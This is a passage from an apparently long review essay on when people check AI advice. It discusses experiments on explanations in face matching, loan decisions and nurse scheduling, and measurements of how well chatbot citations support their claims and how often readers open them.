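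Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their evidence is mixed. When the AI's advice was wrong, these people improved from 2% to 11% on the complete decision, while the others showed no significant gain. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

### Asking about faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, did count requests. In three preregistered experiments, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition algorithm, which was right for 37 of the 40 pairs in each block (92.5%).

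In the first experiment, 80 people judged half the pairs with the algorithm's verdict on screen and half with the verdict hidden until they pressed a key. They requested it on 26.5% of the hidden trials. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. When people had to request the verdict, they were slightly less accurate on pairs the algorithm got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, but the latter difference was not significant because there were so few errors to study.

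Splitting the trials by whether people asked for the verdict shows larger differences. Kokje and colleagues report odds, meaning the number of correct decisions for each incorrect one. When the algorithm was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.5 times as high on trials where people asked as on trials where the verdict was always visible, and 0.72 times as high on trials where they didn't ask. When the algorithm was wrong, people who hadn't asked had about twice the odds of being correct, because they had never seen the bad advice.

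In the second experiment, pressing the key was closer to requesting an explanation. The 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict, and the key revealed a similarity score for the two faces. They asked for the score on 12.6% of trials overall, 12.0% when the verdict was right and 19.9% when it was wrong. Their requests tracked errors a little, but they didn't ask for the score on four out of five trials with a wrong verdict.

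The score accurately reflected how the algorithm decided, since it declared a match whenever the score exceeded 60%. But the score gave people little to check, because it showed the algorithm's confidence in its comparison without showing how features such as the eyes or jaw compared. The ingredient list in the meal task was far more useful because people could compare it with the photograph.

People who asked for the score followed the verdict less often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them less accurate when the verdict was right and more accurate on average when it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that showing the score on request reduced overreliance, which seems too strong. When they compared the two designs as a whole, they found no significant effect on accuracy, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They also cite a 2024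 study by Papenkordt, in which people who requested explanations followed the AI more.

In the third experiment, 86 participants first decided alone and saw the algorithm's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They had no button to request it. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 84% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 59% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, barely above the algorithm's own. However, in 26% of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake, so nothing appeared to make them look again.

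### Looking at an explanation without reading it

People may ignore an explanation even when it is already on the screen. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found this while trying to study trust. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

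In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. That figure probably overstates how inattentive they were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

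People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Users of expert systems had likewise asked for explanations when something looked anomalous. Errors that the user and the AI share therefore get the least attention, even when the explanation is visible.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The explanations don't seem to have helped much with this. Among people with no previous experience of AI, a written explanation persuaded almost as many to switch when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

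Spillner and colleagues found that written explanations changed more minds than no explanation. However, the comparison is confounded because the two conditions come from different rounds of the study, and the researchers replaced the AI between rounds. In the first round, they set the AI's suggestions beforehand and then found reasons to support them, so those explanations could be plausible but not faithful.

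Eye tracking can show how people divide their gaze between an explanation and the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each participant accepted or declined six suggested shift changes with explanations and six without. Each explanation named the criterion that the change would improve most, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The explanations accurately reflected the program's scoring, but to check whether a shift really had too many nurses, participants had to look at the schedule and the forecasts.

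With explanations, the median share of looking time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, 4.5 with explanations and 4.4 without. Three people had not noticed the explanations, but most of the participants' comments on them were positive.

Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations replaced some of the checking and served mainly as reassurance. That may be right, but explanations take time to read, so the schedule's share of viewing time would fall even if participants examined it just as carefully. The total time they spent looking at the schedule did not change reliably. The researchers also did not score whether participants accepted the right suggestions, so it is unknown whether looking less at the schedule led to worse decisions.

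### When checking is worth the trouble

People who only glance at AI advice are not always being careless. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking, and tested this in five studies in which 731 participants had to find the right exit from a maze. The AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In the basic version, the explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

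The first study used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance only in the largest. Checking a marked path for walls is much quicker than solving a large maze, but a small maze can be solved almost as quickly as the AI's route can be checked. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so highlighting may have to save people a lot of time before they respond to it.

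In later studies, participants overrelied on the AI less when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers earned higher pay. They saw the explanations without asking, so these results are about when people use explanations rather than when they request them. Effort and reward should also affect requests, but asking takes extra effort.

The value of a check can be written as a sum:

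*value of checking = (p × d × L) − ((1 − p) × f × G) − c*

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, and *L* is the loss avoided. The second term accounts for wrongly dropping good advice, where *f* is the chance that a check makes the user do so and *G* is the resulting loss. The last term, *c*, is the value of the time spent.

In this invented example, a ward manager is deciding whether to check a suggested shift change. A bad change would cost £200 in agency staff, and she would catch half of the bad changes by checking. If the change is good, she has a 5% chance of rejecting it after checking, which would cost £40. The time she spends checking costs £3.

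| Chance that the advice is wrong | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of dropping good advice | Time | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £2.00 | £1.96 | £3.00 | −£2.96 |
| 10% | £10.00 | £1.80 | £3.00 | £5.20 |
| 30% | £30.00 | £1.40 | £3.00 | £25.60 |

If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, checking every suggestion wastes money. But if the suggestions a user doubts are wrong 30% of the time, she should check those. This is the best argument for showing explanations on request, and its strength depends on how well users' doubts track errors. In the face-matching experiment, 7.5% of all verdicts were wrong, compared with about 12% of those for which people requested a similarity score, so their doubts were only a weak guide.

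In the meal task, a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Comparing the ingredient list with the photograph should have taken seconds and exposed every planted mistake, yet most people who were shown the list immediately still followed the wrong advice. Perhaps they didn't realise that the list could reveal the mistakes. They also had little financial incentive to check, because everyone was paid $2.50 regardless of performance and only the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus.

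Hospital staff have much more at stake, but the manager who spends time checking may not be the one who benefits most. Nurses and patients suffer most from a badly staffed shift, so checking may be worthwhile for the hospital as a whole and still seem to the manager a poor use of her time.

### Comparing people who ask with people who don't

In the face-matching experiments, people followed the verdict more often when they had asked to see it, and less often when they had asked for a similarity score. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for the verdict when they were undecided and for the score when they already doubted the verdict. Their state of mind may have caused both the request and the decision, so the result does not establish that seeing a verdict or a score changes how much people trust the AI.

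Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem. Kokje and colleagues adjusted for how hard each face pair was and how good each participant was at the task, but they could not adjust for how sure each person felt about each pair. Those who didn't ask are also a mixed group, including people who felt certain, people in a hurry and people who, as in some loan decisions, deliberately avoid the explanation.

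Comparing whole designs avoids the problem, because the researchers decide which design each person uses for which cases. A hospital can use the results to decide whether to put explanations behind a button, but they don't show how much opening an explanation helps, since many people never press the button.

Randomly encouraging some users to ask would help answer that question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, each with an explanation behind a button. In a random half of these cases, a message encourages the user to open the explanation.

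| | Encouraged | Not encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 500 |
| User opens the explanation | 250 | 100 |
| User rejects the recommendation | 230 | 200 |

The encouragement produced 150 extra openings and 30 extra rejections, so opening the explanation led to one more caught error for every five cases (20%) in which the message made people open it.

A simple comparison within the group that received no encouragement could be badly misleading. If users rejected 70 of the 100 recommendations whose explanations they opened and 130 of the other 400, the rejection rates would be 70% and 32.5%. The gap of 37.5 percentage points would be almost twice the estimated effect, because people who opened explanations unprompted were already more doubtful.

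The calculation assumes that the message works only by getting people to open the explanation and that it discourages nobody from opening it. The first assumption is weaker, since a "check this" message may make users suspicious even if they never click. One remedy is to show the other half of the users a message asking them to look at the case again, without mentioning the explanation. The experiment should also include correct recommendations, because people would catch every error if the message simply made them reject everything.

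## Loan decisions: dashboards, conversations and the choice not to look

In the face-matching experiments, the only explanation was a similarity score. Lenders' models can be explained in more ways. They work on a table of facts about the applicant, so software can change one fact and run the model again.

### One refused application

Suppose a model scores loan applicants and recommends lending at 60 points or more. It starts at 40, adds one point for every £1,000 of annual income and deducts two for every £1,000 of debt. It also deducts 6 points for a missed payment in the past two years, and another 12 if that applicant owes more than £5,000. The loan officer can't see these rules, and a real model's rules would be far more complicated.

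An applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and has missed a payment. Her score is 40 + 30 − 16 − 6 − 12 = 36, so the model recommends refusing her.

The officer asks what would happen if her income were £40,000. The software changes that one figure and runs the model again, which gives 46 points and another refusal. This answer is exact but covers only that income, so he doesn't learn from it that the model would have recommended lending at £60,000.

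Asking "why?" requires a comparison, because a score is only low relative to some other score. SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, starts from a reference. Here that is a typical applicant who earns £34,000, owes £4,000, has missed no payments and scores 66. SHAP divides the 30-point gap between the three facts by turning the typical applicant into the real one, one fact at a time, and recording how far each change moves the score. The order matters, because the 12-point penalty applies only once both the debts and the missed payment are in place. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order:

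*attribution of a fact = average over all orders of (score after changing it − score before changing it)*

| | Income | Debts | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts changed before the missed payment | −4 | −8 | −18 |
| Missed payment changed before the debts | −4 | −20 | −6 |
| Average (the attribution) | −4 | −14 | −12 |

The officer sees only the last row. In practice, SHAP averages over many reference applicants and usually avoids computing every combination of facts, because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, from 8 with three facts to 2,048 with eleven.

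The attributions add up correctly, but they don't show the rule that links debts to missed payments. Reducing the debts to the typical £4,000 would add 20 points, but an officer who reads −14 for debts might expect it to add 14. The attributions also depend on the reference. If the typical applicant had missed a payment too, the missed payment would score zero and the debts −20.

To find out what would change the result, the officer needs a counterfactual explanation. A program can compute one by trying many altered applications, discarding those the model still refuses and keeping the one closest to the original:

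*find the new values with the smallest distance from the applicant's own, such that score ≥ 60*

The missed payment stays fixed because the applicant cannot undo it. If distance means the total number of pounds changed, the closest successful application has debts of £2,000 instead of £8,000. But the program might measure each change relative to how much applicants typically differ, say £15,000 for income and £3,000 for debts. The closest successful application would then have debts of £5,000 and an income of £36,000. Both results are true of the model, but an officer who sees only one won't learn of the other.

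All three answers are faithful to the model, but none shows whether the applicant would repay. They can still help the officer find a mistake in the data. For example, the applicant's credit file might still list a £6,000 car loan that she paid off last month. The counterfactual shows that the decision depends on £6,000 of debt, which gives the officer a reason to check the file. She might also use it as grounds for an appeal. The answers don't give the officer a similar clue when the mistake is in the model, because, like MYCIN's, they reflect a bad rule as faithfully as a sound one.

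### From a typed question to a calculation

To get these answers, the officer has to know which method to ask for. TalkToModel, a system that Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) present in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, lets him type the question in his own words. It handles "What if her income were £40,000?" in three steps:

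1. A language model translates the question into a short program, written in a special language with 24 operations. Here the program would select her application, change the income and ask for a prediction.
2. The system runs the program on the loan model.
3. It puts the result into a reply.

The language model would select a feature attribution calculation for "Why?" and a counterfactual search for "What would change the result?" The numbers come from the loan model, not the language model.

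The translation can produce a program that answers a different question from the one the user asked. The program will still run, because TalkToModel only lets the language model write programs that are valid in the special language. Slack and colleagues tested the translation on 200 questions about a German credit dataset. Their best version produced exactly the right program for 63.5% of the questions, and for 44.6% of the questions whose structure did not appear in its training data. Some of the other programs may still have given the right answer, and current language models would very likely do better than the small ones used in 2022. Users can also catch some errors because the replies restate the group they describe, such as "data with age greater than 30", much as MYCIN restated a doctor's question before answering it.

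One operation looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. In a sample conversation about diabetes, it finds a group of 53 patients for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. A user whose patient belongs to that group has a good reason to doubt the prediction, and neither an attribution nor a counterfactual would have given her that reason.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel, a conversational system, with a conventional dashboard of clickable charts and tables. Among healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, as did 54% of graduate students in machine learning. Participants answered questions about what the model did, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. They didn't have to decide whether to follow a prediction, so the study doesn't show whether the conversations would help people catch a wrong one.

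A language model can also write an answer without running the loan model. If the applicant asks about an income of £40,000, it might reply that such a large increase would probably secure the loan, which is plausible but, in this case, false. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, distinguish two roles for a language model in explaining credit decisions. As a "translator", it receives a computed ranking of the important features and puts it into words. As an "autonomous explainer", it has to explain the prediction on its own. A translator can still distort the ranking, but anyone can compare its text with the figures it received.

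### The Delft loan experiment

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether conversations of this kind improve decisions (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*). In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, each with eleven facts about the applicant. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's prediction, which was right in seven of the ten cases, and could change their answer. They earned £4 plus 5p for each correct decision.

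About 61 people used each of five designs. One group saw the prediction without any explanation. The other four had access to the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if questions:

- Dashboard: participants opened explanations from a set of tabs.
- Button chat: they chose questions from menus in a scripted conversation.
- Tailored chat: the scripted conversation also drew attention to the facts they had relied on in their first decision.
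- GPT-4 chat: they typed questions freely, and the language model ran the explanation methods and wrote up the results.

He and colleagues report how accurate people were and how often they agreed with the AI. Because seven of the ten predictions were right and there were only two possible answers, those averages also show, to within a couple of percentage points, how often people followed right and wrong advice.

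| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 29% | 65% |
| Button chat | 90% | 87% | 23% | 67% |
| Tailored chat | 85% | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% | 11% | 63% |

People with explanations followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. No group matched the 70% that the AI achieved alone.

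With each of the four explanation designs, people were significantly less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, and GPT-4 chat had a significantly larger effect than the dashboard. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, so individual scores are crude, but the drop from 57% to 11% is large. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, which makes that comparison weaker than the others.

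What people asked depended heavily on the chat's design. On average, each user of the button chat asked 13.5 times how a single fact affects creditworthiness in general, compared with 14.1 times in the tailored chat and 3.6 in the GPT-4 chat. Users of the GPT-4 chat made more use of SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if questions. He and colleagues suspect that the scripted menus steered people's choices by always listing the options in the same order, whereas the GPT-4 chat shuffled its suggested questions. The requests were also not entirely voluntary, because participants in the conversations had to view at least two kinds of explanation before they could move on.

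According to the abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clearest effect on trust was that people with the dashboard or a scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did.

The experiment also measured understanding objectively, by how closely the three facts people called most important matched SHAP's ranking. GPT-4 users did significantly worse on this than the other three explanation groups. This measure has the same weakness as the one in the financial-analysis studies, which scored people by their closeness to the system's experts. Someone who correctly thinks the model gives too much weight to income would get a low score for understanding.

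He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling that one understands something better than one does. People who found the explanations more useful did keep fewer of their right answers, although people who already trusted the AI may have rated its explanations more highly. The illusion doesn't fully account for the GPT-4 results, because those participants tended to report slightly less trust than the other explanation groups but were the least likely to keep their right answers.

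A simpler reason may be that the explanations contained nothing that could expose a wrong prediction. They described how the model reached its output, and a bar chart of influential facts looks much the same whether the output is right or wrong. Participants had no credit file to check the output against, nor anything else like the photograph in the meal experiment. It is understandable that people who cannot check the AI's answer become more inclined to accept it after reading several reasonable-looking explanations of it.

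Participants spent 22 minutes on the study without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with GPT-4, though they probably spent some of those 62 minutes waiting for replies.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chat with a language model for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. Participants found the chat less demanding overall and worked faster with it on the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither design was consistently more accurate. A chat can save a manager from searching for a single figure, but a decision that combines many figures is easier when they all stay on the screen.

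Participants did not prefer the chat as the sole basis for later decisions. This suggests more caution than the Delft participants' behaviour did, but the two studies measured different things. Figliè and colleagues asked people how much they intended to rely on a source of data, and did not test whether they accepted wrong recommendations.

### Choosing not to look

People may also skip an explanation because they would rather not know what is in it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested this with participants who acted as loan officers for a private US lender, deciding on real $10,000 loans. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarises a December 2025 version of the paper, participants considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI rated low-risk and the other high-risk. They could choose whether to see the AI's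 prediction and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of it.

In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) preregistered a study with a planned sample of 2,500. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, so they, like the lender, benefited from repayment.

When a participant's bonus depends on repayment, the value of each piece of information changes. In a simplified, invented example, a participant must choose one of two borrowers and earns $1 if that borrower repays. The low-risk borrower has a 90% chance of repaying, and the other has a 70% chance. Her expected bonus is 80 cents if she picks at random and 90 cents if she follows a prediction that identifies the low-risk borrower. Seeing the prediction is therefore worth 10 cents to her, and nothing to someone on a fixed bonus.

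If the explanation reveals that the model marked a borrower down because of race or sex, the participant must either give up the 10 cents or knowingly profit from discrimination. She can avoid that choice by not looking, which lets her take the higher bonus and still think of herself as fair. Economists call this "moral wiggle room". A participant on a fixed bonus loses nothing by treating the borrowers equally, so she has less reason to avoid the explanation.

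The results fit this account. About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants with a stake in repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to another summary of the paper, Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*.

A dislike of reading explanations would affect both groups, so it could not produce this pattern by itself. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

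Participants had some reason to expect that an explanation would change their minds. They were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when the explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating. Altiorem reports this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters still did not choose equal treatment after seeing the explanation.

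Avoiding the explanation did not protect people from others' judgement. In a further part of the experiment, participants could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had profited from a biased recommendation. They imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a role. Any benefit of avoidance therefore seems to lie in how people see themselves.

The effect of the bonus was small compared with the overall lack of interest in the explanations. Around half of the participants on a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, perhaps because reading it took effort and earned them nothing. The stakes were tiny, whereas a real loan officer might have far more commission to lose, but also an employer who audits decisions. The experiment cannot show which would influence them more.

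Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the profit-maximising one, so a participant who overrode it expected to earn less. The participant was objecting to the grounds of the prediction, whether or not it was accurate, rather than catching an error in the sense used so far. Studies that count only wrong predictions as errors would record this override as underreliance if the low-risk borrower repaid and the other borrower did not.

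She could object only because the explanation explicitly listed race and gender. A model that is never given applicants' race can still penalise them for it through related data such as their postcode. The feature attribution would then list postcode rather than race, and even an officer who was willing to look at it might see nothing wrong.

### Knowing something the model does not

A second experiment, in Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), removed the conflict between fairness and profit. The planned sample was 1,000 people, who would predict whether a past loan applicant had repaid. The AI labelled the applicant high-risk, and participants said how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant's two-year gap in employment had been for professional training. The model's training data mostly linked such gaps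 to dismissal. Participants then said again how much they would pay for the explanation.

The note about training should have made the explanation more useful. Before the note, a participant would probably have predicted default whatever the main reason for the label was, so knowing the reason would not have changed her answer. After the note, it could, because she should discount the label if the gap was the main reason for it and take it seriously otherwise.

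Instead, the amount people offered fell by 25.6%. Perhaps they felt they had already learned what they needed from the note. Everyone made the second offer after the first, so waning interest could also explain some of the fall. But when Chan walked people through the two possibilities, their offers rose by 23.7%, which suggests that many had not seen how the two pieces of information were related.

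This matters for any system that provides explanations only on request. A loan officer who knows why an applicant stopped working can judge that fact better than the model can, and asking for an explanation would show her whether her knowledge bears on the recommendation. Chan's participants were in that position, yet they valued the explanation less than before.

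## AI answers with citations: whether sources support the claims and whether readers open them

The participants in the Delft loan experiment had nothing outside the AI to check its predictions against. A chatbot that cites web pages gives its users an outside source. If the doctor from the nitrofurantoin example asks one whether the drug suits a patient with weak kidneys, he can open the link beside the answer and read the page. The link protects him from a wrong answer only if he opens it and the page answers his question.

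### How a link gets into an answer

Most chatbots with web search turn the question into search queries, add the results to the language model's input, and then have the model write an answer that cites some of them. A link in the answer shows that the page was part of the input, but not that the sentence came from it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training.

A system can write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini does this when a user chooses "Double-check response". Gemini highlights accurate claims in green and dubious ones in red, and the user can click on a highlighted claim to see the sources. The claim cannot have come from these sources, because it was written first, but they may still be good evidence for it. A guideline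 that confirms a claim about kidneys is just as useful to a doctor if the system found it after writing the claim.

A model can write a reference from memory, the same way it writes the rest of its text. In that case it did not consult the cited page while answering, and sometimes no such page exists.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly all the cited links came from search results, and at most about 5% came from the model's memory. Only 1–2% of citations were invented. Invented citations are far more common in other settings. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions rates of 11–57% across commercial models.

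Amani and colleagues then split the answers into single claims and had a language model check each claim against the pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, and a link elsewhere in the answer supported some of the other claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims were also the least accurate.

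Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots use pages without crediting them. They may be right, but their check compares a claim with a page, which doesn't show where the model got the claim. A model that learned in training that nitrofurantoin works poorly in patients with weak kidneys can say so without using the retrieved pages, even if dozens of them support the claim.

A better test is to repeat the same prompts without giving the model the pages. The researchers did something close to this by switching off web search. GPT-5.3-chat's average score for factual accuracy fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, so searching clearly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Average scores don't show whether the two sets of answers made the same claims, but Claude's answers were evidently no less accurate without the pages.

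Links also don't show what the system left out. In the donated histories, ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned and Grok cited 2%. A doctor who opens every link in an answer could still miss a retrieved page that disagreed with it. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues checked the citations of AI search engines by hand in 2023. According to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, they found that inaccurate sources and unsupported statements were frequent. Two measures describe such problems:

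- *citation recall = statements that their citations support ÷ all statements*
- *citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations*

Suppose the doctor receives an answer of ten sentences with nine links.

| Sentences | Links | Links that support their sentence | Sentences with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 and 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
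| Total | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/9, or 67%. A system could raise its precision to 100% by citing only sentence 1, but recall would then fall to 10%. Sentences 9 and 10 lower recall even if they are true, because the answer gives the doctor no way to check them. Both measures also count every sentence equally. If sentence 6 gives the level of kidney function below which the drug should be avoided, the five good links on sentences 1 to 5 don't make up for the bad link on sentence 6.

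Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports with links, using questions from a set of 130. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who checks only that a link works and is on topic would therefore miss most of the bad citations.

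When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when combining many pages. A long report full of links can look better researched than a short one even when its citations are less reliable.

Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that in a test called FACT, cited pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes work in which Xu and colleagues classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported.

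Different scoring rules probably explain part of the gap. Onweller and colleagues applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the link may have been a citation for the last sentence only. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the language model used to check it returned an uncertain verdict. Their figures may therefore be too harsh, but even the 94% figure means that about one citation in seventeen is bad.

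General figures may be too optimistic for medicine. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that high-stakes fields were the most vulnerable to links that do not exist. It also reports a test of 100 research tasks from ten fields, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The scoring rules for medicine and law had the heaviest penalties.

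A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit in which 71% to 86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another audit, detection software labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but where the label is right, the reader may be checking an AI-generated claim against unverified text from another model.

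### How often people open sources

Logs of readers' behaviour are the clearest evidence of whether they open sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's references got the most attention; students hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the chatbots, including some with poor references. The sample is tiny and the chatbots date from July 2025, but people who have just been asked to judge accuracy probably check references more than usual.

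The 308 people in Kim and colleagues' experiment also left most links closed. Each person saw four answers with three links each, and participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers. While 189 people never opened a link, 45 opened at least one for every answer. Participants were no more likely to open a link when the answer was wrong. In the face-matching experiment, by contrast, requests for a similarity score were slightly more common in cases with errors.

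People seem more likely to open sources when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with two documents that they could click to open within the page. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites another study in which putting evidence behind a dropdown button led people to engage more with sources.

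The comparison with Kim and colleagues' participants is loose because the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and had only two documents to read. Their behaviour still fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking, since opening a box on the same screen takes less effort than going to another website and searching it for the relevant sentence.

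People's reports of using sources can differ from records of whether they opened them. Warren and colleagues' participants almost always opened at least one document, but they named the evidence as a basis for only 68% of their decisions. Some may have opened a document and found nothing useful in it. Their reports were also questionable, because one group received an "explanation" that only repeated the AI's verdict and certainty, yet said they had used it in 34% of their decisions. Surveys that ask people whether they check sources rely entirely on such self-reports.

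A smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran before their experiment suggests that people ask for sources even less often than they open them. In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. ChatGPT often gave no sources unless asked, and participants rarely asked. They asked more often after the researchers showed them examples of follow-up prompts, so some may not have thought of asking before.

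One participant had a question about grains of rice that double on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size, and she accepted it until she checked a source.

Habits from everyday searching carry over only partly to professional decisions. A doctor who prescribes the wrong antibiotic may harm a patient and have to answer for it, so checking a source should be worthwhile more often than it is for someone looking up the size of a Go board. But the doctor may already know the guideline, in which case leaving the link closed is sensible, or may be too busy with a full waiting room to open it. The document the doctor most needs may also be the patient's own record, which is not on the web. Logs of clinicians opening evidence links are therefore a better guide to doctors' behaviour than search data.

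### What links do to judgement

Kim and colleagues' preregistered experiment tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. Each of the 308 US adults in the study answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting facts rather than an account of how Theta reached its answer, so they could not be judged on faithfulness to a model's reasoning. Every participant saw each of the four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

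The top two rows of the table come from the experiment. The bottom two, calculated from those, show how often people would decide correctly with an AI that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time.

| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed a wrong answer (overreliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
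| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 58.1% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong, as in the Delft experiment. Links made people follow wrong answers less and right answers slightly more, though Kim and colleagues do not report the increase for right answers as significant on its own. When an answer had both an explanation and links, overreliance was almost as high as when it had neither.

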